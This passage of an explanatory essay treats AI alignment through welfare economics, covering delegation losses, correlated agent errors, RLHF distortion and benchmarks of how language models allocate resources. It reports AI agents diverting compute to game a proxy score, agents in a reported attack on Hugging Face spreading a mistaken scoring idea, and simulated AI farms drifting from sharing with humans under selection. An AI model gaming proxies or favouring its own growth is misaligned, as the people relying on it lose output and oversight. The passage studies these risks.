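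Measurements with current AI systems cover only part of this problem. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested how well a document survives repeated editing by a language model. They gave 19 models real documents, such as an accounting ledger, from 52 professional fields and asked for a reversible change, such as splitting the ledger into one file per type of expense. A fresh session then had to reverse the change. A perfect editor would return the original document, so any difference counted as damage. Each test chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits.

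The three leading models lost about 25% of the content on average. OpenAI's GPT 5.4, for example, kept 94.3% after the first round trip and 71.5% after the tenth. A constant rate of loss would have left only 56%, so Williamson's formula overestimates the loss here. But losses continued, and after 100 edits GPT 5.4 had kept less than 60%. Short tests also predicted the results of longer ones poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both kept about 91% after two edits, but after 20, GPT 5 kept 48% and Kimi K2.5 kept 64%.

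Laban and colleagues found that the damage was less steady than the averages suggest. Most round trips did little or no harm, and about 80% of the damage came from a few that each caused a loss of at least 10 percentage points. Correcting errors between steps therefore looks promising. If a check had caught and reversed every large failure by GPT 5.4, the model's loss after 20 edits would have been roughly 5 points instead of 28.5. Finding the failures may be hard, though, because the leading models mostly altered content rather than deleting it, and a wrong figure in a ledger is harder to notice than a missing page.

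This experiment tested how well models pass on documents, not goals. The researchers also wrote every instruction themselves. In a chain of agents, each agent would write instructions for the next, which could make the losses worse. However, newer models may do much better. The score of OpenAI's models after 20 edits rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models already made no significant errors.

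Giving subordinates a result to achieve may also reduce the loss. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy*, a study of 215 departments, found that control over outputs passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while control over behaviour showed almost no consistency between levels. A city could therefore tell its transport agent to get 95% of pupils to school on time and let the agent choose the methods. But this target is a proxy objective, so even if it passes down the whole chain unchanged, it may lead the last agent to drop the pupils who live furthest away.

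### Many agents at once

Suppose a health ministry sets the clinics' share by averaging the recommendations of 100 AI agents, each of which typically misses the right share by 10 points. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the average misses by about 10/√100, or 1 point. If the agents are copies of one model and all make the same error, the average misses by the full 10 points. If harm grows with the square of the error, the copies do about 100 times as much harm as the independent agents.

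Real errors may be somewhere in between. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average typically misses by

10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/100)

This comes to 3.3 points with a correlation of only 0.1, and adding more agents could not reduce it below 3.2. A ministry worried about this would gain more from adding a few differently trained models than from a thousand copies.

Averaging reduces errors only when the decisions contribute to a shared result. If 100 towns each let one agent set the town's clinic budget, a town that gets 10 points too little gains nothing when another gets 10 points too much. For these towns, using copies of the same agent is no worse than using independent agents, except where the towns depend on something in common, such as the national supply of nurses.

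Agents that start with different errors can also come to share one by communicating. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) gives an example from reports on the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent posted its findings on a message board, along with a mistaken idea of how its task would be scored, and later agents accepted the mistake.

### Small mistakes that move a market

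In 1985 the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen showed that *near-rational* people, who lose almost nothing by their mistakes, can still noticeably change the whole economy. Each person's loss depends on the square of the error, as it does with slightly wrong budget weights, but the effect on the market is proportional to the error itself.

Suppose a saver should have half of her money in shares, which return 5 percentage points a year more than a safe account and have a volatility of 20%. Her AI manager puts in 55% instead. By the standard formula for weighing risk against return, the error costs her the equivalent of about $1.25 a year on savings of $10,000. But if every saver uses the same model, their demand for shares rises by a tenth, which could noticeably raise the price.

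A saver has almost no reason to replace a manager over a small error, so the error could last for years. If it makes shares too expensive, investors who notice can sell, which would reduce the effect. But in Akerlof and Yellen's model, near-rational behavior still affected the economy when only some firms were near-rational. Errors in different directions would cancel out, so the danger is greatest when most savers rely on the same AI model.

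Prices can also restrain AI agents. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents value both profit and a proxy score, which they might raise by passing an evaluation without solving the intended problem. When agents divert computing power to the proxy, the amount of useful AI work falls, so firms want fewer workers and wages drop. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less.

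This restraint weakens if diversion raises the risk of a disaster that hits every firm. The disaster would reduce profits but not the proxy score, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive and leads to more diversion. The same economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and these produced a single outcome with relatively little diversion. This is weak evidence because it rests on the models' guesses about a very simple economy.

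### Selection among agents

The agents' preferences stay fixed in these market examples, but they could drift if agents that keep more for themselves produce more copies. A type of agent that multiplies 1% faster per generation than the rest doubles its numbers relative to theirs about every 70 generations, and grows from one in a thousand to half the population in about 700 generations.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that competition will favour selfish systems in this way. It answers the objection that people do the selecting by arguing that people who select AI systems for competitiveness produce much the same result as natural selection would. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), whose author co-wrote a philosophical reply, calls the argument "not compelling as it stands". Economic models help identify the conditions under which selection removes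 alignment.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models firms that own machines whose software divides output between new machines and goods for people. New machines inherit the software, sometimes with small errors. If buyers can see exactly what the software does, machines programmed to favour making more machines sell at low prices and disappear. But if buyers have even slightly imperfect information, the only stable outcome is one in which machines produce only more machines and no goods for people.

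Very small errors cause this collapse. For example, suppose a machine that diverts an extra share d of its output to new machines gains d in growth, while the market's penalty is 10d², because small differences are hard to detect. An error of 0.2 gains 0.2 in growth but loses 0.4 to the penalty, so it dies out. An error of 0.05 gains 0.05 and loses only 0.025, so it spreads, and the next small error can start from there. If the penalty were ten times as large, the steps would only have to be smaller. In the model, better but imperfect monitoring therefore can't prevent the collapse, though it would probably slow it.

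Chassang studies whether agents could police each other without human control. In his simulation, 100 farms run by an OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, grow barley or hops and must trade to make beer. They send some beer to humans and invest the rest in expansion. Each farm follows a short written "constitution", which it revises after every round. Each round, 40 farms are replaced, mostly by copies of the farms that invest most. Chassang ran the simulation ten times for each starting constitution, with 100 rounds per run.

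| Starting constitution | Beer produced | Beer sent to humans | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give humans at least half | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% |
| Also refuse to trade with farms that don't commit to sharing | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% |
| Also refuse farms that aren't selective about their own partners | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% |
| Relax these rules when few farms share | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33% |

Sharing declined under every constitution. Under the first three, it had fallen to about 6% in the last 20 rounds. Stricter trading rules kept the share higher for longer but also blocked useful trades, so humans received hardly any more beer under the third constitution than under the second.

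Chassang's theory explains why strict enforcement eventually fails. Suppose enforcers give away half their beer and trade only with each other, while selfish farms keep everything. Enforcers then grow faster only while they make up more than two-thirds of the population, so selfish farms can take over once they exceed one-third. With repeated random changes, selfish farms will reach that point far more often than enforcers will recover. The "pragmatic" farms in the last row avoid much of this disadvantage by giving less and trading more freely when they are losing.

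Selection may not explain the whole decline. In each round, every farm had a 25% chance that one of its principles, of which it could have up to ten, would be rewritten from scratch. If each of the ten places was equally likely to be chosen, these rewrites alone could replace the sharing principle in half of all lines of descent within about 27 rounds. The pragmatic farms' advantage is also uncertain, because it was only borderline statistically significant with ten runs per constitution.

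Exact copying would prevent this drift. Software can be copied perfectly, and anyone with the original can check that a copy is identical, which isn't possible with an owl drawn from memory. But copying doesn't help if agents learn or rewrite their instructions while they work, as Chassang's farms do.

People could also change which agents multiply. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models alignment as a service that slows an AI's growth. If people reward aligned and selfish systems equally, selection never favours alignment. It favours full alignment once the extra help and rewards that aligned systems receive are large enough to outweigh the lost growth. People can only direct rewards this way if they can tell the two kinds of system apart, and in Ely and Szentes's model they miss the smallest differences.

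## Whose welfare should the AI's preferences match?

So far the city's residents have shared one welfare function, W, and an AI was well aligned if its own function was close to W. Real residents want different things, and the city's budget may also affect people who live elsewhere. Before anyone can measure an AI's preference error, someone has to decide whose welfare counts and how to add it up.

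### The village downstream

An AI system can be *directly aligned* with its operator's goals without being *socially aligned* with everyone it affects. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a developer builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that the system is increasing political polarisation, and leaves it running. The system is directly aligned because it achieves the developer's goal, but it is not socially aligned because it increases polarisation.

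The city's budget can fail in the same way. Suppose the AI has exactly the residents' weights and chooses the split of 50, 30 and 20, so their regret is zero. But the new flood walls push the river towards a village downstream, and each unit spent on them lowers the villagers' welfare by 0.005 points. Economists call this an *externality*, an effect on people who haven't agreed to it and receive no compensation. If a point of welfare counts the same in both places, the best split is about 54, 32 and 14, so the city still builds walls, but smaller ones. Korinek and Balwit stress that social alignment means weighing externalities properly, which rarely means reducing them to zero.

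Some harm to outsiders is acceptable. When two companies' AI systems compete for customers, each harms the other company, but most countries allow this because it benefits consumers. Korinek and Balwit would therefore count both systems as aligned with society, provided both obey the law. They also expect larger groups to agree on less, so a system that serves humanity would have fewer clear instructions than one that serves a club.

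In theory, direct alignment would be enough if the operator cared about everyone as much as about herself. But if she misjudges what people want, or they change their minds, she is in effect a dictator unless a democratic process can correct her.

### Adding up welfare

A *social welfare function* gives each outcome a score for society as a whole. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's utilities, while a Rawlsian one, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the worst-off person's.

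In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published an argument for adding. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, still rely on it to justify using weighted sums for AI systems that affect many people. It makes three assumptions:

- Each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, meaning the average utility weighted by probability.
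- Society ranks them in the same way, using its own welfare function.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is society.

It follows that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities (plus a constant, which makes no difference). Society is indifferent whenever everyone is, so social welfare can depend only on the list of people's utilities. Because everyone uses expected utility, a coin flip between two prospects has a value exactly halfway between theirs, both for each person and for society. So if one list of utilities is halfway between two others, its social welfare must be halfway between theirs, and only a weighted sum always has this property.

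Neither the theorem nor people's choices determine the weights. Multiplying every number in someone's utility function by ten changes none of her choices, even between gambles, but it makes her count ten times as much in the sum. Suppose a vacant plot has room for a dialysis unit or a park. Ana needs dialysis and wants the unit, while Ben slightly prefers the park. Their choices don't reveal that Ana has more at stake. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that such comparisons are value judgments that no observation could confirm.

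But people make such comparisons all the time, and hardly anyone would doubt that Ana has more at stake than Ben. Any budget treats some people's gains as worth more than others', so refusing to compare them doesn't avoid the problem. Putting everyone's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 gives Ben's mild preference the same weight as Ana's need. Korinek and Balwit point out that if we instead treat each extra dollar as equally valuable to everyone, welfare is just total consumption, however unequally it is distributed. Robbins's objection seems to show that an AI can't discover the right weights from people's choices alone, but not that all weights are equally good.

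Another objection concerns fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a weighted sum scores flipping a coin the same as choosing the first patient. Many people think the coin flip is better, as the economist Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967.

A council could avoid comparing strengths of preference by using only people's rankings, but majority votes on rankings can produce a cycle. A majority may prefer clinics to schools, another majority schools to flood defence, and a third flood defence to clinics. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, every rule for combining rankings violates at least one of a few reasonable-looking conditions unless it makes one person a dictator.

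### Two groups

Even when everyone agrees on the weights, a small loss for the city can be a very large loss for a few people. Suppose 90% of residents belong to one group and 10% to another, and welfare is

W = 0.9 ln(x1) + 0.1 ln(x2)

where x1 and x2 are the amounts that the two groups receive out of 100 units. The best split is 90 and 10, which gives every resident the same amount. An AI with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 chooses 99 and 1 instead. By the Kullback-Leibler formula used earlier, the regret is

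0.9 ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144

This allocation is as bad overall as losing 13% of the budget. But members of the larger group each receive 10% more than they should, while members of the smaller group each receive a tenth of their proper share.

If the city had lost 13% of its budget and divided the rest properly, everyone would have 13% less. The utilitarian function gives this outcome the same score as the AI's split. A Rawlsian function would rank the AI's split far lower, because the worst-off residents lose 90% instead of 13%.

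The total is even less informative when the group is smaller. In each row of the table, the AI gives the smaller group a tenth of its proper weight.

| Smaller group's share of the population | AI's weight on it | Loss, as a share of the budget | What the group receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 13% | a tenth of its share |
| 1% | 0.001 | 1.4% | a tenth of its share |
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 0.14% | a tenth of its share |

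A council that accepted any system with a loss below 2% would accept the last two, so it should also check each group's result separately, especially with a language model that may value some groups more than others.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total welfare subject to a limit on the harm to any person or group. In their model, each person cares about a fixed list of features of a decision, such as a kidney patient's age or time on the waiting list, and her utility is a weighted sum of these features. A system's *impact* is a list of the average change its choices make to each feature. Each person's welfare is then a weighted sum of these changes, so finding the best system is a standard optimisation problem, even with limits on harm. Protecting the worst-off person as far as possible, as a Rawlsian would, is a special case.

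In the two-group city, a rule guaranteeing every group at least half its proper share would give the smaller group 5 units and reduce the total loss from 13% to 2%. But somebody would first have to decide which groups the rule protects and what their proper shares are.

People who know their answers will affect a weighted sum also have a reason to exaggerate how much they care. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that they lose this reason if the system holds a vote on each question and counts only which option each person prefers. But the system then also ignores how strongly honest people feel.

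### What people's comparisons leave out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard training method, usually works with similar information, because people mostly just pick the better of two answers. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much welfare RLHF can lose when people disagree. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. With a distortion of 2, people could end up with as little as half the achievable average utility.

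In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers x to y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

The number β sets how reliably people choose the option they value more. If β is 5, someone who values x more than y by 0.1 picks x 62% of the time. If she values x more by 1, she picks it 99% of the time. The second difference in value is ten times the first, but it raises the probability above 50% by only about four times as much (49 points instead of 12).

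Strong preferences therefore count for too little. Suppose the city could build the dialysis unit or any one of many other projects. For 19.9% of residents, the unit is worth 1 and every other project is worth 0. The rest value the unit at 0 and every other project at 0.1. The unit's average value is 0.199, and any other project's is 0.080. Yet when any two projects are compared, each wins exactly half the time, even if one of them is the unit.

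Every comparison then looks like a coin toss. If each resident makes only one comparison, no method can identify the unit, however many residents take part. A method that has to guess among many projects will almost certainly choose a worse one, so its distortion is about 2.5. Gölz and colleagues use a population of this kind to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

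which is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when it is 5 and 5.0 when it is 10. More reliable choices make the problem worse, because someone with a slight preference then chooses almost as consistently as someone with a strong one. Asking each resident several questions might help, since a method could notice that the same people keep choosing dialysis. But the lower limit still applies to RLHF, because it doesn't use such patterns.

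*Nash learning from human feedback*, a proposed alternative to RLHF, achieves this lowest possible distortion. It searches for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average in people's comparisons. RLHF's distortion can be about twice as high when β is large, even if the trained model doesn't have to stay close to its base model.

RLHF does worse because of how it combines people's preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data, RLHF's reward model ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. This is the *Borda rule* from voting theory, which favours widely acceptable options over those that some people love and others dislike. The ranking also depends on which alternatives people happen to see.

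For example, suppose 60% of residents prefer a clinics budget to a schools budget, so clinics wins. If the options then include a slightly worse copy of the schools budget, which everyone ranks just below the original, clinics still wins 60% of its comparisons. But the original schools budget wins 40% against clinics and 100% against its copy, an average of 70%, so schools now comes first although nobody has changed their mind. Language models readily produce many versions of the same answer, so Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural weakness to test for. They also report that many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair. A 10% minority that always disagrees with everyone else would then not appear in the data.

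Gölz and colleagues' most alarming result is that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β when the trained model has to stay close to its base model. For example, there may be three answers, A, B and C, where nearly all comparisons involve C but the base model almost never gives it. The reward model is then fitted mostly to the comparisons with C and may rank A and B in the wrong order. If it does, the trained model will favor the worse of the two, because it has to stay too close to the base model to give C often.

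*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that this extreme loss comes from the mismatch between the comparison data and the base model. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. Oko and colleagues study a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards, and find that in a typical case its distortion is roughly proportional to β × B, where B is a limit on the logarithm of how much more or less common any answer is in the data than in the base model's output. A thousandfold mismatch makes B only about 7. If the data come from the base model, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

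The reply makes RLHF look much better, but it does not reduce the minimum loss, which comes from information that comparisons leave out. Both papers analyse worst cases, so neither establishes how much welfare is lost with real chatbots.

### A good average can still hide a bad result for a group

Even when distortion is low for the whole population, it can be high for some groups within it. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) develop a method that gives users different answers depending on their groups. They prove that it can achieve the lowest possible worst-case distortion for every group on a chosen list at once, even if the groups overlap.

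A test of the new method used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. Each method received only one simulated comparison per person and used these to set how often to serve each coffee. The list of groups had six overlapping entries, including people with children and people who work from home. The worst-treated group had a distortion of 1.08 under the new method, 1.28 under Nash learning, and 1.12 when the four coffees were served equally often. Compared with equal servings, Nash learning made the population as a whole better off but several groups worse off.

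The test was exploratory, and the researchers chose the groups partly by judgment after seeing some of the data. Scarcity is a bigger obstacle for allocation. Every group can get the coffee it likes best, but each group might do best by receiving the whole budget, and the whole city has to share the same flood walls.

### When each principal has an agent

Often each city or company has its own AI instead of sharing one. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study what happens when several principals each leave all their decisions to their own agent.

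Suppose two cities face each other across a river, and a high wall on one bank sends floodwater to the other. If both build low walls, each city scores 99. If only one builds high, it scores 100 and the other scores 0. If both build high, each scores 1. Each city delegates the decision to an AI that shares the city's preferences exactly and makes no mistakes. Each city scores higher with a high wall whatever the other does, so both AIs build high and average welfare is 1 instead of 99. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and individually capable agents can lose almost all of the difference between the best and worst possible scores this way.

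Their main theorem separates the possible causes of such a loss. The principals' average welfare falls short of its maximum by at most

(4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

- IAᵢ measures how well agent i is aligned with its own principal, from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. The strength of that principal's preferences is m̂ᵢ, the number of principals is n, and K is a constant that depends on how we measure the distance between preferences.
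- w₀ is the agents' lowest average score when each responds to the others in the way that is best for itself, and wₑ is the lowest when they also make mistakes. The difference is the cost of individual incompetence.
- w* is the highest average score the agents could reach together. CC, their collective capability, is the share of the gap between w₀ and w* that they gain by cooperating, if they make no mistakes.
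- r converts the agents' scores into the principals' welfare, and R corrects for differences in scale between agents.

In the river example, alignment is perfect, nobody makes mistakes and the scales match, so the most the cities can lose is (1 − CC) × 98 points. That is 98 points without cooperation and 49 if their agents close half the gap. Better alignment between each AI and its own city wouldn't reduce this loss.

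The problem of comparing people's welfare also arises here. Suppose two equally large cities share 100 units of vaccine, and each city's welfare is the logarithm of what it receives. One city's agent has the same preferences as the city but scores every outcome nine times as high. If the two agents cooperate perfectly by maximising the sum of their scores, this city receives 90 units and the other receives 10. Nothing is wasted, as Sourbut and colleagues prove in general, but if the cities' welfare is weighted equally, the split is as bad as losing 40% of the vaccine and sharing the rest equally. To avoid this, each agent must multiply its city's welfare by the same factor, and someone has to decide how to compare the two cities' welfare.

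### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that combined preferences are the wrong target. People's stated preferences may not match their welfare or what is morally acceptable, and may change with context. They also object that training often treats a judgment about one standard, such as whether an answer is harmful, as a person's overall preference. They propose that each AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those norms.

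This would change how a hospital designs an AI that assigns beds. To teach the AI people's preferences, the hospital might ask them which of two patients they would rather admit, and the AI could then learn to disfavor smokers or foreigners. Under the alternative, the hospital would ask patients, staff and the public what should count. They might agree on urgency and likely benefit, and rule out wealth and nationality. The AI would then have to follow these norms even when most people would prefer a different patient. An auditor could look for breaches without knowing anyone's utility function. A charity that distributes food could agree on different norms for its own system.

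The proposal seems to work best for ruling options out. A ban on discrimination by nationality still permits thousands of budgets, and a norm of treating the most urgent patients first doesn't determine how much money to move from clinics to schools. Any rule that does determine this implies weights, so choosing the rule involves the same difficulties as setting the weights directly.

Korinek and Balwit reach a compatible position from welfare economics. They accept that society can't rank every option, and suggest holding AI systems to the rankings that nearly everyone accepts, such as those based on human rights. Where people disagree, they leave the choice to individual freedom or to political institutions. An AI that allocates money could combine both approaches by excluding whatever the agreed norms forbid and using explicit weights to choose among the remaining options. Regret would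 then measure its performance only within those limits.

Agreement on norms also depends on who takes part. If residents, nurses and teachers settle the norms for the city's budget without inviting the villagers, an AI could flood the village while following every norm.

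## How do AI systems allocate resources today?

Researchers have studied how language models divide goods, assign work, choose working hours and shop, nearly always in simulations. The models often make much worse choices than they could have, but giving goals the wrong weights is only one of the causes. Some models pick an equal split from a list but fail to produce one themselves, and others change their priorities when the request is reworded.

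### Dividing goods

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested four models on ten small division problems that people had answered in a 2007 experiment by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and newer versions have since replaced all four. Each model answered each problem 100 times.

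There can be several defensible ways to divide even three goods between two people. In an example from the paper, the two people, here called Ana and Ben, value goods A, B and C differently. Ana values them at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Ana gets | Ben gets | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | What the split achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | B | 80 | 40 | The highest total |
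| A | B and C | 45 | 65 | The best result for the worse-off person |
| A | B | 45 | 40 | Neither would rather have the other's share (C goes to waste) |
| C | A | 35 | 35 | Exact equality (B goes to waste) |

People did not agree on one principle either. Across the ten problems, their most common kind of answer was an exactly equal split with no other merit, but it made up only 12.4% of answers. Still, they chose equality far more often than the models did. In one problem with a single exactly equal split, 32.6% of people chose it, whereas GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did.

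The models also made little use of money to even out allocations. One problem had three people, three goods and 5 units of money. If each person gets a suitable good, the goods are worth 45, 40 and 45 to them, and giving all the money to the second person brings everyone to 45. This answer was found by 55.1% of human respondents, but in only 8% of GPT-4o's attempts, 2% of Gemini's and none by the other two models.

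GPT-4o and Claude seem to put more weight on equality than these results suggest. When Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a short list of splits to choose from, GPT-4o chose the equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in four of the five. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose it. The models' explanations of their choices partly explain the difference. Without a list, they tended to hand out goods one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which often leads to a high total value but rarely to equality.

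GPT-4o and Claude seem to go wrong at least partly in searching for a split, so changing their values would not necessarily fix the problem. When the researchers told the models to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o minimised it in about 17% of its answers and the others hardly ever did. A city that tested such a model only by asking it to choose between finished budgets would miss this problem.

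### Judging an offer

An AI that negotiates for a client has to judge whether the client's share is acceptable. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 150 people on this task. Each person or model played one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. In one example, the pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 in total. That is more than a quarter of the value, but the pirate may still prefer another pirate's share.

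Each model gave about 1,500 answers to the same questions as the people. DeepSeek-R1 matched the corresponding person's answer least often, at 55%, and Phi-4, a small open model, matched most often, at 67%. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in the study, reached 61%. Each answer amounts to either "fair" or "unfair", so random guessing would match about 50% of the time. No model could have reached 100%, because people often disagreed about the same share. If three out of four people accept a share, the best possible answer matches only 75% of them.

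Models and people agreed most when the share was very small or very large. In between, the models were stricter and more reluctant to call a share fair if the pirate would have preferred someone else's. They were also more self-interested. People sometimes agreed to a swap that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, while the models essentially never did. A client may want a negotiator like that, but a council using the same model to predict how residents would react to a budget would overestimate how selfish they are.

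Han and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the smaller models on the human answers. The models mostly learned to give the most common answer. This improves the score but leaves out the views of people who disagreed. The researchers suspect the available datasets are too small to teach the models more than this.

### Handing out work

Most real allocators make a series of decisions and can learn from the results. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models in a simulation of this kind. Each model assigned tasks to 12 smaller language models that stood in for workers, and workers counted as better off when they got more tasks. The simulation had 63 cases with 50 tasks each. The workers differed in ability, so giving tasks to the best ones increased output but left the others with little.

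The researchers scored each allocator by

(1 − Gini coefficient) × return on investment

The *Gini coefficient*, a standard measure of inequality, is 0 when all workers get the same number of tasks and approaches 1 when one worker gets them all. The return is the number of tasks completed successfully, divided by their cost. The researchers ran some simple rules for comparison.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
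|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose the worker with the fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: choose among the workers with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Only five of the 20 models beat random choice, and none beat either of the two simple rules. A model's popularity as a chatbot did not predict its score. GPT-5-High was near the top of a well-known public ranking but came last here.

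Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean towards utilitarianism, sacrificing equality for output. The models produced a lot of inequality but gained little output from it. Even the most efficient model had a return of 69, little more than half of what a utilitarian could have achieved by following the simple efficiency rule. Compared with random choice, GPT-5-High gave up about half of the equality and raised the return by less than a third.

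Part of the explanation is that the models had poor information or used it badly. The workers came with ratings of their general ability, and models that ranked high as chatbots tended to trust these ratings over the workers' actual results. The allocators also saw only the three most recent rounds in detail, so they had little chance to learn who was good at the tasks. The experiment therefore cannot show that the models' values were to blame, rather than wrong facts or poor choices.

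The instructions also had a large effect. When the researchers allowed only one sentence of explanation, DeepSeek-V3's equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening penalties for inequality, or promising rewards for equality, raised the score by 0.08 on average across ten models and lowered the return by about 6 or 7 points. An organisation that measures a model's balance between equality and output should therefore repeat the measurement whenever it rewrites the instructions.

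### How many lives for one?

A study can also infer a model's weights from many simple choices. *Utility Engineering* drew the most attention for its "exchange rates" between human lives. Its researchers made GPT-4o choose between pairs of outcomes involving different numbers of lives in different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, a is how strongly the model responds to that number, and b is its general leaning towards the country. Two outcomes are worth the same to the model when their utilities are equal. Using this method, *Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The model might deny this preference if asked directly.

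The exchange rate depends heavily on a. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. When d is 0.46, the exchange rate is about 1.6 to 1 if a is 1, but about 10 to 1 if a is 0.2. So a model with a slight leaning towards one country can appear very biased if it barely responds to the number of lives. Such insensitivity would still be a serious fault in a system that divides a health budget, but it is different from valuing Americans at a tenth of Japanese people.

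The format of the questions also matters. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could also answer that it was indifferent. A model that has to choose will produce a ranking even if it has no real preference.

Khan and colleagues found the same fragility in ordinary opinion surveys. They asked five leading models of the time 180 questions, changing only the order of the answer options or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. An evaluator could therefore make a model look closer to one country's values than another's just by reversing a scale.

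Dollar values estimated by a language model can also be unreliable. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that $10 would compensate them for swapping the better item for the worse. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* uses checks of this kind and finds evidence against such dollar values.

Models may still have stable tendencies. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers models' trade-offs from their decisions under uncertainty, such as how they weigh false alarms against missed cases. These inferred trade-offs predicted later actions much better than the models' own descriptions of their preferences. For a hospital, the sensible test is therefore to give the model realistic admission decisions, with the details presented in several ways, and see whom it admits.

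### Working hours chosen by an AI

The clearest measurements of regret come from an experiment in *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) in which the best choice was known. Five AI systems chose a worker's weekly hours from 27 options between 5 and 70. A table showed each option's after-tax income, fatigue, unmet need and overall score. The score was weekly income minus a penalty for fatigue, minus half of any shortfall below $400. The researchers varied the worker's wage, the tax rate and the instructions, and recorded 4,500 answers.

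When the AI was told to act as a personal assistant and maximise the worker's score, it chose the best option in all 450 runs. In 720 other runs per system, the instructions added a second objective, more completed work, which the platform employing the worker wanted. The systems then behaved very differently from one another.

| System | Too many hours | Too few hours | Best option | Average loss in weekly score |
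|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9 | 0 | 711 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek | 21 | 15 | 684 | 1.66 |
| GLM | 20 | 65 | 635 | 16.02 |
| GPT-mini | 196 | 11 | 513 | 16.16 |
| Qwen | 132 | 92 | 496 | 15.43 |

The average loss is the worker's regret, measured by the displayed score. The average error in hours can understate this loss because errors in opposite directions cancel out. This happened with Qwen, whose choices were only 0.15 hours a week too high on average, compared with 1.54 for GPT-mini, although the two systems caused similar losses. GLM departed from the best option less than half as often as GPT-mini, but some of its errors were much larger. Its worst choice lost 1,024 points, compared with 295 for GPT-mini's worst.

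The errors also affected different workers. GPT-mini and Qwen added hours mainly for the two lowest-paid of the five workers, an average of 4.4 and 3.1 hours a week. GLM mostly reduced the hours of the highest-paid worker.

It is debatable whether these departures count as errors, because the instructions asked the AI to consider the platform's interests. Claude almost always favored the worker, which would count as a failure for the platform. But the other systems also rarely struck the balance that the researchers had calculated. Only 18 of GPT-mini's 720 choices and 21 of Qwen's were the best under the researchers' objective, which combined the two interests. The researchers had not told the systems how that objective weighted each interest, so matching it exactly would have required some luck.

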